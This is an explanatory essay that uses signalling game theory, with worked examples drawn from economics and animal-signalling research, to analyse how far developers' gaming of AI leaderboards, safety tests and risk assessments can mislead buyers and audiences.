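# How Much Gaming Can a Trusted Signal Bear? Game Theory and the Evidence from AI Leaderboards, Model Self-Reports and Risk Assessments

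## What it means to game a trusted signal

In economics and game theory, a signal is anything that an audience observes and uses to judge something it cannot see. Employers read degrees as signs of ability, and lenders read credit scores as signs that a borrower will repay. Anyone who benefits from a favorable judgment has a reason to game the signal, which means raising it without improving what it is used to judge. For example, a school can drill its pupils in last year's exam questions, and a restaurant can write its own reviews.

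Gaming of this kind seems to limit itself. A fake review is worth writing only while diners believe reviews, and if fakes multiply, diners stop believing reviews and the reward for writing another fake disappears. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez (2013) describe the end point in *Communication and Common Interest*: "If no one is listening, there is no point in talking." It is less clear how tight this limit is and whom it protects.

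Much of what outsiders know about artificial intelligence comes from signals that interested parties can affect. Leaderboards rank models by test scores or users' votes, and a high rank brings a developer customers and investors. Users and regulators may treat a model's self-reports, such as statements about what it can do or why it gave an answer, as evidence. Public risk assessments, meaning the forecasts and warnings that companies, researchers and campaigners issue, shape what governments and voters believe about dangers that are hard to measure directly.

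### A developer, a buyer and a safety score

Suppose a developer offers an AI model and knows whether it is safe. The buyer sees only whether the model passed a safety test. In game theory, the developer is the sender, the buyer is the audience (economists usually write "receiver") and the test result is the signal.

Suppose the buyer believes that 30 in every 100 models are safe. After seeing a model's test result, the buyer should revise that belief by Bayes' rule, which compares how often safe and unsafe models produce that result. If all 30 safe models pass, and 7 of the 70 unsafe ones also pass because their developers trained them on the test questions, then 30 of the 37 models that pass are safe. A pass should therefore raise the buyer's belief that the model is safe from 30% to 30/37, or about 81%.

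The buyer needs some idea of how much faking goes on to do this calculation, but how much faking is worth doing depends on how buyers respond to a pass. An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour and belief in which nobody can gain by changing course alone and the beliefs fit what people actually do. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018) sorts equilibria by how senders behave. In a separating equilibrium, safe and unsafe developers send opposite signals, so the buyer learns which are safe. In a pooling equilibrium, they behave alike, and the buyer learns nothing from the signal. In a partially separating equilibrium, their behaviour overlaps only in part, so the buyer is better informed but still unsure.

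### Effort, influence and informativeness

A claim that gaming is bounded could be about gaming effort, influence or informativeness. Gaming effort is how much gaming senders do, whether or not it fools anyone. Influence is how far the gaming moves the audience's belief. Informativeness is how much the audience can still learn from the signal after allowing for the gaming.

The effort people put into gaming a signal can differ greatly from the influence they have on its readers. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) mentions letters of recommendation that overstate a candidate's abilities to readers who fully expect it. If every referee inflates by the same amount and every reader subtracts that amount, all that effort has no influence, and the letters are as informative as honest ones would be. A reader's reply to the online essay *Maybe Lying Can’t Exist?!* gives an example of the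 opposite case. Of every 100 people in a population, 49 are good and 51 are evil, and all of them tell the truth except two of the evil ones. If a stranger answers yes to "are you good?", your belief that they are good should rise from 49% to about 96%. Very few people game this signal and it remains highly informative, but each liar is almost completely trusted.

So a bound on effort limits how much senders fake. A bound on influence limits how wrong the audience can end up about a sender, and a bound on informativeness would set a minimum on how much the audience can still learn from the signal. Evidence for one of these bounds is not yet evidence for the others.

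### The faking game

The game below is an original calculation with invented numbers. A share p = 0.3 of developers have safe models, which pass the test at no cost. The rest have unsafe models, but they can fake a pass at cost k = 1 and gain B = 4 if the buyer trusts it. The buyer gains 2 by trusting a safe model, loses 3 by trusting an unsafe one, and gets nothing by walking away. If the buyer believes a passing model is safe with probability x, trusting it is at least as good as walking away when 2x − 3(1 − x) ≥ 0, so the threshold for trust is t = 3/5.

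In equilibrium, some unsafe developers must fake a pass while others do not, and buyers must trust passes only some of the time. If no unsafe developer faked, a pass would prove safety, so buyers would trust every pass and an unsafe developer could gain 4 − 1 = 3 by faking one. If they all faked, every developer would pass and the buyer's belief that a developer is safe would stay at 30%, well below the threshold for trust. Buyers would then trust nobody, and each faker would lose 1.

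Let g be the share of unsafe developers who fake. By Bayes' rule the buyer's belief after a pass is

x = p / (p + (1 − p)g).

Buyers will trust some passes and refuse others only if the two choices are worth the same to them, so x has to equal t. Solving for g gives

g = p(1 − t) / ((1 − p)t) = (0.3 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 0.29.

Unsafe developers will split between faking and not faking only if a fake breaks even. If buyers trust a pass with probability q, a fake brings in qB on average and costs k, so it breaks even when q = k/B = 1/4. Both steps apply a general rule, stated by Pawlick and colleagues, that in a mixed equilibrium each side's mixture leaves the other side indifferent between the actions it uses.

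Per 100 developers, with one buyer facing each, the outcome looks like this.

| | No test | Test that nobody can fake | Test that costs 1 to fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes from safe models | – | 30 | 30 |
| Passes from unsafe models | – | 0 | 20 |
| Buyer's belief after a pass | – | 100% | 60% |
| Passes that buyers trust | – | 30 | 12.5 |
| Buyers' total gain | 0 | 60 | 0 |

Gaming is therefore bounded even though nobody polices it. About 20 of the 70 unsafe developers fake a pass, and the other 50 do not. But buyers do exactly as well as they would with no test at all (bottom row). Of the 12.5 passes they trust, 7.5 come from safe models and earn them a total of 15, while 5 come from unsafe models and lose them a total of 15.

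This result does not depend on the particular numbers. Fakers hold back only when buyers hesitate to trust the signal, and buyers hesitate only when trusting it no longer benefits them. Gaming therefore starts to be limited only once the signal has lost its value to buyers. The fakers do not profit either, because 20 fakes cost them 20 and they earn 20 from five sales at 4 each. Buyers lose, and so do the developers of safe models, who could have sold to 30 buyers and now sell to 7.5.

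The test result is still informative, even though it is worthless to the buyer. A pass doubles the buyer's belief that a model is safe, from 30% to 60%, and a fail proves that it is unsafe. The result carries about 0.40 bits of information about safety, compared with 0.88 for a test that nobody could fake. But the buyer never learns enough to make trusting the model strictly better than walking away, which the buyer could have done without the test.

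Influence can also be measured. Buyers put the chance that a faker's model is safe at 60%, when after an honest fail they would have put it at 0%. They also give a safe model a 60% chance of being safe, when after a clean test they would have given it 100%. Across the hundred developers, 20 fakers gain 60 percentage points each and 30 safe developers lose 40 each, so the total gain and the total loss are both 1,200 points. Faking moves credibility from safe developers to fakers but leaves the buyers' average belief at 30%, which is correct.

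The formula for g contains neither k nor B. If the cost of faking, k, doubles to 2, unsafe developers fake just as often as before, but buyers trust half of all passes instead of a quarter. This helps the makers of safe models but leaves buyers no better off. Faking stops only when k exceeds B, because it then loses money even if buyers trust every pass.

This limit on gaming holds only if safe models are scarce enough that buyers would refuse an untested one (p below t). If 70% of models were safe, buyers would be right to trust every pass even if every unsafe developer faked one, so nothing would limit the gaming. The calculation also assumes that every buyer has the same stakes, and changing those stakes can weaken or remove the limit.

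The probability of trust, k/B, falls with the cost of faking, k, so a cost of 0.1 supports trust in only one pass out of forty. When faking is free, trust falls to zero, because any trust would lead every unsafe developer to fake. The ceiling on faking effort also disappears, because a free fake that nobody believes gains and loses nothing. Any faking rate from 29% to 100% is then consistent with equilibrium, and at 100% a pass carries no information. The signal's influence is still limited, but only because nobody acts on it.

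### The same game in biology

Researchers on animal signalling call this pattern a hybrid equilibrium. Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, study it in the Sir Philip Sidney game, in which a child is either needy or healthy and can signal need at some harm to itself, and a parent decides whether to hand over a resource. They give three conditions for the hybrid. The parent must want to give to a needy child but not a healthy one, the harm from signalling must be too small to deter healthy children from faking need, and a parent with no information must prefer to keep the resource. With a buyer in place of the parent, these become the conditions of the faking game: the buyer buys only if the chance of safety reaches a threshold, k is below B, and p is below t.

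*Content in Simple Signalling Systems* (Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao, 2017) works through an example that provides a check on the formulas above. Low-quality males lose ½ by giving the display of a high-quality male and gain 1 if a female accepts them. In equilibrium, they fake a third of the time, and females accept half of all displays. The formulas give the same two figures if a quarter of the males are high-quality.

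The mixture can describe a population in which some developers always fake and others never do, so no individual has to randomise at a rate that takes algebra to find. Kane and Zollman simulated populations in which successful strategies spread, using 1,000 random versions of the game and 1,000 starting points for each. Partly honest signalling evolved much more readily than the fully honest kind that high signal costs can support. It did best when costs were low but not extremely low. As the cost approached zero, partly honest signalling moved towards a state in which the parent never gives, just as trust disappears in the faking game.

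In their analysis, the populations playing the hybrid's four strategies need not settle over time. They can cycle, as in matching pennies. Faking spreads when trust is high, trust then collapses, faking declines, and trust returns. In that case, the 29% rate of faking in the faking game is the centre of a cycle, and a sample of the market taken at a bad moment would show much more faking.

Other studies found similar results. In *The Dynamics of Costly Signaling*, Wagner studied education as a signal of ability to employers and found that full honesty was unlikely to emerge, while partly communicative mixtures mattered a great deal. Chisausky and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the importance of stochasticity to hybrid equilibria*, added chance events to the simulations and found that populations could still reach the hybrid and stay there over a range of signal costs. *Condition-dependent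 trade-offs maintain honest signalling* describes a laboratory experiment by Rubin and colleagues in which people with conflicting interests developed partly informative communication. Simulated animals and laboratory volunteers are very different from AI developers, but these results suggest that players can end up near the equilibrium without calculating it.

### Lies, deception and the expected lie

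Sobel distinguishes lying from deception, though a faked pass might naturally be described as both. A message is a lie if it has an accepted meaning that the sender believes is false, however the audience reacts. It is deceptive if the sender could have sent another message that would have left the audience with beliefs closer to the truth. More precisely, the beliefs after the deceptive message are a weighted average of the beliefs the other message would have produced and beliefs that give the truth zero probability.

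By these definitions, the inflated letters of recommendation are lies that deceive nobody, which Sobel calls puffery. A poker player can also deceive without lying by betting big on a weak hand, because a bet has no accepted meaning that could be false. Some test scores may be more like bets than statements. Nobody can use a signal to deceive an audience that ignores it.

A faked pass in the faking game is both, provided that people take "passed" to mean "safe". It leaves the buyer thinking the model has a 40% chance of being unsafe, when an honest fail would have made it 100%. Sobel shows that deception can persist in equilibrium even when the audience reasons perfectly, using a nearly identical example in which one type of sender always gives the favourable message and another gives it some of the time.

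That last point has troubled people, because the buyer knows the rate of faking and has already allowed for it. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* illustrates the difficulty with fireflies. A firefly approaches a patch of forest that holds a mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6, and otherwise nothing. Mates flash. When a predator first copies the flash, the firefly is certain it has found a mate, and is wrong. Once the species has adapted, a flash means a mate with probability 2/3 and a predator with probability 1/3. A predator's flash now raises the firefly's belief in a predator from 1/6 to 1/3, which is closer to the truth, so it is hard to say how the flash deceives the firefly.

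Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, answered that the predator is sneaky but not deceptive. They compare the flash to turning over one of three cups and finding no ball. You still don't know where the ball is, but you know more than you did. Another reply to the essay shows a difficulty with this view. Suppose you are looking for something that may lie in any of four directions, and two thirds of witnesses are helpful while the rest want to hinder you. The thing is in the north, and a hostile witness points south. Your belief in "north" rises from 1/4 to 1/3, yet you go south. Fallis and Lewis, in *Animal deception and the content of signals*, have since offered a new account of what signals mean, under which mimicry does mislead its victim.

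Shea and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by asking which state of the world keeps both sides using the signal. Females keep responding to the costly display because high-quality males give it, so its content is "high quality", and that content is false when a low-quality male displays. Shea and colleagues call this deception if the female accepts him and attempted deception if she does not. By this definition, a quarter of the fakes in the faking game are deceptions and the rest are attempted deceptions.

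The faking game poses a milder puzzle than the fireflies do, because a model is either safe or unsafe, so a pass has no third possibility to rule out. When an unsafe model fakes a pass, the buyer's belief that it is unsafe falls from 70% to 40%. Fallis and Lewis accept that this kind of shift is misleading on any measure of accuracy, and that a receiver can know about the deception and still be misled. The buyer correctly believes that 40% of passing models are unsafe but is still wrong about this particular one. A buyer who underestimated the rate of faking would also be wrong about passing models as a group.

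## The view that audiences discount the gaming they expect

Gaming wastes effort but misleads nobody if the audience can discount it, as readers do with inflated letters of recommendation. In what economists call signal jamming, a sender puts hidden effort into inflating a signal, and the audience expects the inflation and allows for it. Economists also use models of signal jamming to explain why senders keep inflating when they know that nobody is fooled.

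### The manager's rat race

Economists first developed this argument while studying managers' careers. Eugene Fama suggested in 1980 that managers will work hard without bonuses because they care about their reputation in the labour market. In *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999, first published in 1982), Holmstrom built a model to determine when this is true.

In the model, a manager's yearly output is the sum of talent, effort and luck, and employers see only the total. Neither the manager nor the employers know the manager's talent at first, but they share the same initial estimate of it. Employers pay each year's wage in advance, based on the output they expect, so a good year raises the next year's wage. The manager therefore has a reason to work harder and hope that employers mistake the effort for talent.

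Employers cannot see effort, but they know what managers want, so they can work out how hard a manager in this position will work. They subtract the effect of that effort from the output before judging talent, so the hard work earns the manager no extra credit. Holmstrom still describes the manager as "trapped", as in a rat race, because employers would subtract the same amount if the manager slacked off, and would conclude that the manager had less talent.

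Effort that raises output is not gaming, since the employer gets more. But the trap works the same way when the effort produces nothing of value, as in Holmstrom's example of students who work hard for better grades when the work has no productive use.

### Subtracting the expected gaming

The same reasoning applies to a score that senders can inflate:

score = quality + gaming + noise.

Suppose that quality and noise are both normally distributed, quality around a mean that the audience knows and noise around zero. The sender decides how much to game without knowing its exact quality or the noise. The audience cannot see the gaming but expects a certain amount, ê.

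If there were no gaming, the audience should still not take a score at face value, because an unusually high score is probably due in part to luck. It should move only a fraction of the way from the mean towards the score. With normal distributions, the best fraction is

w = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise).

The less noise there is, the closer w is to 1 and the more the audience trusts the score. An audience that expects gaming subtracts it first, so

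belief = mean + w(score − ê − mean).

For the sender, one more point of gaming raises the score by 1 and the audience's belief by w, whatever ê is. If each unit of belief is worth B to the sender, that point is worth Bw. Let e points of gaming cost c·e²/2, so that each further point costs more than the last. The cost of a little more gaming is then c·e per point, and the sender stops where this equals the gain:

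e = Bw/c.

In equilibrium the audience's expectation is correct, so ê is also Bw/c. The audience subtracts exactly as much gaming as the score contains, so it forms the same belief it would have formed from an honest score.

Suppose, for illustration, that the variance of quality is 4 and the variance of noise is 1, so that w = 0.8. With B = 5 and c = 2, every sender games by 2 points. Suppose also that mean quality is 8 and that one sender's quality and noise add up to 10. Gaming raises its score to 12. The audience subtracts 2, moves 0.8 of the way from 8 to 10, and estimates the sender's quality at 9.6. If the sender did not game, it would score 10, and the audience would still subtract 2 and estimate its quality at 8, the average.

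The table shows what this sender gets, counting 5 for each unit of belief and taking off the cost of gaming.

| | Audience expects no gaming | Audience expects 2 points of gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Sender does not game | Belief 9.6, payoff 48 | Belief 8, payoff 40 |
| Sender games by 2 points | Belief 11.2, payoff 52 | Belief 9.6, payoff 44 |

In both columns, the sender gets 4 more by gaming than by abstaining, so it games whatever the audience expects. But the audience comes to expect gaming, so the sender gets 44 instead of the 48 it would have had if nobody gamed. It would be willing to promise to stop if the audience could check that it kept the promise.

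Each sender puts 2 points of effort into gaming here, but the gaming has no influence. The score is also equally informative with or without it. In both cases, the score reduces the variance of the audience's beliefs about quality from 4 to 0.8, which is about 1.16 bits of information.

The audience may not need to know B and c. If it knows that average quality is 8 and sees that the average score is 10, it can infer that senders are adding 2 points. A reader who only wants to know which of two senders is better doesn't need to subtract anything, because adding 2 points to both scores doesn't change their order.

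### Trust, stakes and the amount of gaming

Gaming rises with w, so the more the audience trusts a score, the more senders inflate it. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) derives the same relationship from a two-period version of Holmstrom's model, in which the manager's effort equals w. In the example above, raising the variance of the noise from 1 to 4 would cut w to 0.5 and gaming to 1.25 points. Senders therefore game a precise test more than a noisy one. The precise test is still better, because the audience can subtract the gaming from either score, and the precise score then has less noise left in it.

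*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), a paper on AI benchmarks, similarly distinguishes a predictable bias in scores from noise that grows as a benchmark loses validity. Readers who know the bias can remove it. As the noise grows, they should give scores less weight, which gives developers less reason to game a failing benchmark but leaves readers with less information.

The audience also puts less weight on each new score as its record of past scores grows. In the example, the weight is 0.8 for the first score, 0.44 for the second and 0.31 for the third. A sender who cared each time only about the belief produced by the latest score would cut its gaming from 2 points to 1.1 and then to 0.8. In Holmstrom's model, effort likewise falls toward zero if talent is fixed, but settles at a steady level if talent keeps changing. AI developers are probably closer to the case of changing talent, because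 each new model creates new uncertainty about quality.

Raising the stakes, B, always increases gaming. Doubling B from 5 to 10 doubles the gaming to 4 points and quadruples its cost, from 4 to 16. If B were 50, every sender would add 20 points, and the audience would read a score of 30 as 9.6. In the faking game, the share of unsafe developers who faked did not depend on B, because buyers' distrust limited faking. Here the audience never loses trust in the score, so gaming is limited only by its cost.

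### Coffee prices and company earnings

Fudenberg and Tirole (1986), in *A "Signal-Jamming" Theory of Predation*, applied the idea to a firm that has just entered a market. The newcomer does not know how profitable it will be and uses its current profits to decide whether to stay. An established rival can distort that decision by driving those profits down. Rasmusen (1997), in *Signal Jamming and Limit Pricing*, notes that in the original models the established firm does not know the size of the market either, so it distorts the newcomer's data without having a secret of its own to hide.

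*Predatory Pricing Strategic Theory and Legal Policy* illustrates this with a dispute over coffee. In 1971 Procter & Gamble began testing its Folger brand in a few cities in the eastern United States, where General Foods dominated the market with Maxwell House. General Foods cut its prices in those cities, at times to less than the cost of the unroasted beans. Procter & Gamble could hardly miss the price cuts, but it could not tell how many customers would choose Folger at normal prices. It took eight years to complete its expansion, partly for this reason according to economists who testified in the case. (The Federal Trade Commission eventually ruled that the pricing was lawful, because it found that General Foods lacked market power.)

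The audience therefore has to work out how much a signal is distorted, not just know that someone is distorting it. If it cannot, the distortion acts as extra noise, and the audience learns less.

Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, studied a case in which the audience can correct for the gaming. Managers can raise this year's earnings at the expense of next year's, for example by spending less on looking after clients. Investors cannot see them do it, but they know how much to expect and discount the reported earnings accordingly. Stein compares the result to a prisoner's dilemma. Both sides would prefer that managers didn't inflate earnings and investors took them at face value, but managers would then be too tempted to fool the investors. Stein therefore rejects the argument that "since managers can't systematically fool the market, they won't bother trying".

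The model also gives the price of this trap. Suppose that managers will sell a share π of their stock at today's price, that investors give current earnings a weight α in their forecasts, and that the discount rate is r. To report one more dollar now, managers will give up as much as

(1 + r)/(1 − π) × (1 + πα/r)

dollars of next year's earnings. With r at 10%, managers who plan to keep all their stock will give up at most $1.10, which is the efficient amount. If they plan to sell a tenth of it and α is 0.5, they will give up $1.83. Investors value the company correctly, but the company they own is worth less because its managers have passed up good investments. An audience can lose from gaming that does not mislead it.

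It is hard to tell from an audience's reactions whether senders are gaming. Share prices tend to rise when companies announce new investment, and Michael Jensen took this as evidence that managers do not need to cut investment to please the market. Stein replied that managers who are too reluctant to invest will announce only exceptionally good projects, so investors should welcome the news even more. Hermalin and Weisbach review later research in which managers seemed to prefer investments that pay off quickly, especially when their pay depended on the share price. This fits the prediction that managers will game, but it does not establish that investors discount the gaming by the right amount.

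### When lying is costly

In the models of Holmstrom and Stein, senders know no more about their own quality than the audience does, but an AI developer may well know more. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) shows that an audience can still infer the truth from a better-informed sender if lying is costly and quality has no upper limit.

In one of their examples, the sender knows the true value x, which can be any number from zero up, and reports a number m. The audience wants to believe x, but the sender wants it to believe x + b. The sender loses the square of the gap between the audience's belief and x + b, plus k(m − x)² for misreporting.

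Let ρ(x) be the report that a sender of value x makes in equilibrium. If the sender raises its report slightly, the audience's belief rises by 1/ρ′(x) times as much, where ρ′ is the slope of ρ. Setting the gain from the higher belief equal to the cost of the bigger lie gives

b = ρ′(x) × k × (ρ(x) − x).

The sender at zero tells the truth, because the audience cannot think any worse of it. Every sender above zero exaggerates, by an amount that rises with x and approaches b/k. This limit resembles the earlier formula Bw/c, since both divide the sender's gain from a higher belief by its loss from producing that belief.

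If b/k is 2, for instance, senders with true values of 0.39, 1.27 and 4.09 report about 1.39, 2.77 and 5.99. Each true value leads to a different report, so the audience can work out the true value from the report. A sender who truthfully reported 4.09 would do worse than by exaggerating, because the audience would take the true value to be only 2.35.

Kartik and colleagues acknowledge that other equilibria can exist, in which different senders make the same report. The result can also fail when an informed sender and its audience interact over time. In *Learning from Manipulable Signals*, Ekmekci, Gorno and colleagues (2020) found that as both sides become extremely patient, the audience learns nothing useful from a noisy measure that the sender can manipulate.

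### When the best senders run out of room

Many scales have a maximum, and *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) studies what happens when neither quality nor the sender's claim can exceed it. Senders must exaggerate to distinguish themselves from those just below them, but near the top they run out of higher claims to make. Weaker senders still make distinct claims, while the strongest all claim the maximum.

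Kartik's formulas show how large this crowd can be. Suppose that quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and that senders want to seem 10 points better than they are. Suppose also that a lie of a given size hurts a sender as much as an equally large gap between what the audience believes and what the sender wants it to believe. Senders below about 86 then exaggerate by up to 10 points, and the audience can work out their true quality. Everyone from 86 upwards claims 100. The audience reads that claim as 93, the group's average, so a sender at 86 gets 7 points too much credit and a perfect one gets 7 too little. If lying hurt senders half as much, the group claiming 100 would grow from the best 14% of senders to the best 24%.

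The audience still discounts correctly on average, but it can no longer tell the best senders apart. The faking game is an extreme case, because a pass is the highest result available and the makers of safe models cannot outdo the fakers. Staying silent may not help a sender either. When Kartik lets senders withhold information and all of them want to seem as good as possible, there is an equilibrium in which the audience assumes the worst about anyone who stays silent, so nobody gains from silence.

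Tests with a maximum score have the same weakness. If every sender adds 2 points on a test marked out of 12, everyone who would honestly have scored between 10 and 12 gets full marks, and the audience can't tell them apart by subtracting points. A wider scale helps because those top 2 points are then a smaller part of it. On an AI benchmark, this means adding harder questions, and *The Benchmark Ceiling* argues that writing them depends on scarce expert judgment.

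### What the audience has to know

All these results depend on how much the audience knows about the senders. Holmstrom assumes the manager's preferences are public, and in Kartik's model everything except the sender's quality is common knowledge. If senders' stakes or costs differ in ways the audience cannot see, it cannot correct every sender's signal by subtracting the same amount.

Even when all senders are alike, the audience can subtract the wrong amount. Suppose that the cost of gaming in the earlier example, c, falls from 2 to 1 and the audience does not notice. Senders now add 4 points, but the audience still subtracts 2, so it ranks the senders correctly but overestimates every sender's quality by 1.6. The average score has risen from 10 to 12, which would reveal the extra gaming if the audience knew that average quality had stayed at 8. But in AI, quality really is improving, so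 a rise in scores could come from better models, more gaming or both.

Discounting also requires the audience to reason correctly, and a credulous reader who subtracts nothing will be misled. Hermalin and Weisbach cite psychological research finding that people tend to give too much weight to new signals and too little to what they already knew. In the model, w is then too high, so senders gain more from each point of gaming and will do more of it.

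## The view that gaming wears away the information in a signal

An audience can be right on average and still learn very little. In the signal-jamming model, the audience loses no information because gaming has a downside for senders and they all game by the same amount. Some information is lost, however well the audience reasons, if exaggerating has no downside for senders or if they exaggerate by different amounts that the audience cannot see.

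### Cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it and nobody can check it. Crawford and Sobel (1982) built the standard model in *Strategic Information Transmission*. An informed sender gives a message to an audience whose interests only partly match the sender's, and the audience then makes a decision that affects them both.

Suppose a developer knows its AI model's reliability, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100. A customer wants to estimate this number correctly, while the developer wants the estimate to be b points too high. Each party's loss is the square of the difference between the customer's estimate and the estimate that party wants.

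If b is 5, the customer cannot trust an exact figure. A developer at 40 would report 45 to a customer who took reports at face value, and 50 to one who had learned to subtract 5. This escalation never stops here, but it does in the models with lying costs, because those costs rise with the size of the lie.

Vaguer claims can remain credible. Suppose that developers describe their models as "poor", "fair" or "good", and that customers take these words to mean below 13, from 13 to 47, and above 47 out of 100. The customers' best estimates are the midpoints, which are about 7, 30 and 73. A developer at 40 would like an estimate of 45. Saying "fair" gets it 30, which is 15 too low, while saying "good" would get it 73, which is 28 too high. It therefore tells the truth, because the only exaggeration available would miss 45 by more.

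The cuts between the words have to fall where a developer does not mind which word it uses. If three neighbouring cuts are c₁, c₂ and c₃, a developer at c₂ wants an estimate of c₂ + b, so this must lie halfway between the two midpoints:

c₂ + b = ½ × [(c₁ + c₂)/2 + (c₂ + c₃)/2].

This rearranges to c₃ − c₂ = (c₂ − c₁) + 4b, so each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b. With b = 5, three intervals have lengths L, L + 20 and L + 40. These add up to 100, so L is 13.3 and the cuts fall at 13.3 and 46.7. Four intervals would need more than 0 + 20 + 40 + 60 = 120 points, but the scale has only 100. Dean's (2017) lecture *Cheap Talk* derives the general rule, which on this scale allows p intervals only if 2bp(p − 1) is less than 100.

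| Conflict of interest, b | Most intervals possible | Cuts | Share of the variance that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2, 9, 19, 33, 51, 74 | 4% |
| 5 | 3 | 13, 47 | 19% |
| 10 | 2 | 30 | 37% |
| 20 | 2 | 10 | 73% |
| 25 or more | 1 | none | 100% |

Once b reaches a quarter of the scale, the customer learns nothing. When b is smaller, each word covers a wider range near the top of the scale, where developers most want to be. If b is 5 and a customer hears "good", the customer's estimate will be right on average, but the model could be anywhere from 47 to 100.

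Nobody lies or spends anything on gaming in this equilibrium. The information disappears because the customer knows that developers would exaggerate if the customer believed more precise claims. Developers also lose from this. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) notes that the sender's expected loss equals the audience's loss plus b². With b = 5, a developer would lose 25 on average if it could commit to honesty, but it loses about 184 if it can't.

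Crawford and Sobel showed that messages sort senders into intervals under much more general assumptions. Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the proof and repaired it in a corrigendum, but the theorem stands. The table gives the best case, because there is always another equilibrium in which messages carry no information and receivers ignore them. The literal meaning of the messages doesn't matter either. Dean points out that senders could use the names of football teams.

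### When some senders are better at gaming

Test scores differ from cheap talk because they usually cost something to inflate, and that cost can keep them informative. In the classic models of costly signals, better senders find a high signal easier to produce, so each level of quality leads to a different signal and the audience can work out the sender's true quality. Gaming then wastes effort, but the audience loses no information. Frankel and Kartik (2026), in *How Wasteful is Signaling?*, calculate that in one family of such models senders waste a fraction β/(β + σ) of their potential gains, where β measures how steeply the reward rises with the audience's opinion and σ measures how steeply the cost of a signal falls as quality rises. If β and σ are equal, senders waste half of those gains.

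That conclusion holds only if senders differ in quality alone. In *Muddled Information* (2019), Frankel and Kartik let senders differ in two ways. A sender's natural action is what it would do if nobody were judging it, such as the score it would get without gaming. Its gaming ability is how easily it can raise the score above that level. A high score can then come from a good sender or a good gamer, and the audience cannot subtract the gaming because it does not know which one produced the score.

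Gaming ability includes willingness as well as skill. Frankel and Kartik's *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019) gives the example of a search engine meant to rank websites by relevance. Some owners can optimize their pages for the search engine more easily than others, and some are more willing to do it. AI developers could differ in the same ways. Some may have more staff to tune a model to a benchmark, and others may have scruples about doing so.

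Fischer and Verrecchia (2000) had made a similar argument about company accounts. A manager sees the company's earnings and issues a report that may be biased. Investors cannot adjust perfectly for the bias because they do not observe the manager's objective, according to the summary in Nguyen's *Reporting Bias* (2015). Fischer and Verrecchia found that share prices respond less to reports when bias is easier to add and when investors know less about what managers want. They also found that managers can benefit from being able to bias their reports if investors are uncertain enough about the managers' motives.

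The damage this does depends on how much senders actually differ. Bertomeu, Cheynel and colleagues studied investors' uncertainty about managers' objectives in a large sample of companies, and concluded that earnings management is less common than earlier accounting research implies. Gaming may have done more damage to credit scores. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (2019) describes consumers who spread their spending over several cards, which improves their scores without making them less likely to default. It quotes Mark Zandi, chief economist at Moody's, who worried that scoring models "may not be telling us the same thing that they have historically".

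### What happens as the stakes rise

The main result of *Muddled Information* is that higher stakes make a signal less informative about natural actions and more informative about gaming ability. The calculation below is original, but it uses the linear model from *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*.

In the signal-jamming model, every sender gamed by Bw/c points, where w was the weight the audience gave the score, B the value of a higher belief and c the cost of gaming. Suppose now that B/c differs between senders and equals s × γ. The stakes, s, are the same for everyone, while γ is a sender's own gaming ability, which the audience cannot see. Leaving out noise,

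score = quality + swγ.

Suppose that quality and γ are independent and normally distributed, each with a variance of 1. The audience can still subtract the average amount of gaming. It cannot subtract the differences between senders, and these add s²w² to the variance of the score. The best weight is the share of the score's variance that comes from quality:

w = 1/(1 + s²w²), or w + s²w³ = 1.

The weight appears on both sides because senders game more when the audience trusts the score more, and this gaming makes the audience trust it less. If s is 2, for example, w is 0.5, since 0.5 + 4 × 0.125 = 1.

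In the table, "spread" means the standard deviation across senders, so a spread of 1 equals the spread of true quality. With these variances, w is also the fraction of the variance in quality that the score explains, and 1 − w is the fraction of the variance in gaming ability that it explains.

| Stakes, s | Learned about quality, w | Learned about gaming ability, 1 − w | Spread of gaming, sw | Spread of its influence, sw² |
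|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 68% | 32% | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 1 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 20% | 80% | 2 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 4.6% | 95.4% | 4.57 | 0.21 |

Gaming effort rises without limit as the stakes rise, though slowly. This follows from rewriting the formula for w as s = sw × (1 + (sw)²). At high stakes, the stakes must grow roughly eightfold for gaming to double.

Influence does have a ceiling. A sender whose gaming ability is one standard deviation above average gains sw² in the audience's eyes, and

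sw² = sw/(1 + (sw)²).

This can never be more than ½, because (1 − sw)² cannot be negative. It reaches ½ when s is 2 and shrinks towards zero as s rises further. The maximum is half the spread of true quality, however widely gaming ability varies. This limit applies to typical differences between senders, not to each sender's gain, so someone three standard deviations above average could still gain 1.5 when s is 2.

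As the stakes rise, w falls towards zero, until the audience learns almost nothing from the score.

So if an audience reasons correctly, the feedback between trust and gaming limits how far gaming can sway its beliefs, because the audience stops relying on the signal. This doesn't prevent senders from wasting effort on gaming or preserve the information in the signal.

The makeup of the audience's errors also changes as s rises. When s is 2, the variance of the errors is 0.5, half from gaming and half from giving real quality too little credit. When s is 100, the variance is 0.95, of which gaming accounts for only 0.04. Nearly all the harm then falls on good senders, because the audience gives their scores very little weight.

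When s is 10, the audience can rate a lower-quality sender above a higher-quality one. It rates a sender 0.4 above average if the sender's quality is two standard deviations above average and its gaming ability is average, but 0.8 above average if those two traits are swapped. The audience knows that such reversals happen, but it cannot identify this one.

These numbers hold only if quality and gaming ability are independent. If better senders tend to be better gamers, a high score is more trustworthy than the table suggests, and gaming can have more influence. If weaker senders tend to be better gamers, strong enough incentives can make a high score a sign of low quality, as Frankel and Kartik's slides on the model (2020) show. Information about natural actions still falls as the stakes rise under the broader assumptions of *Muddled Information*, which do not require linear formulas.

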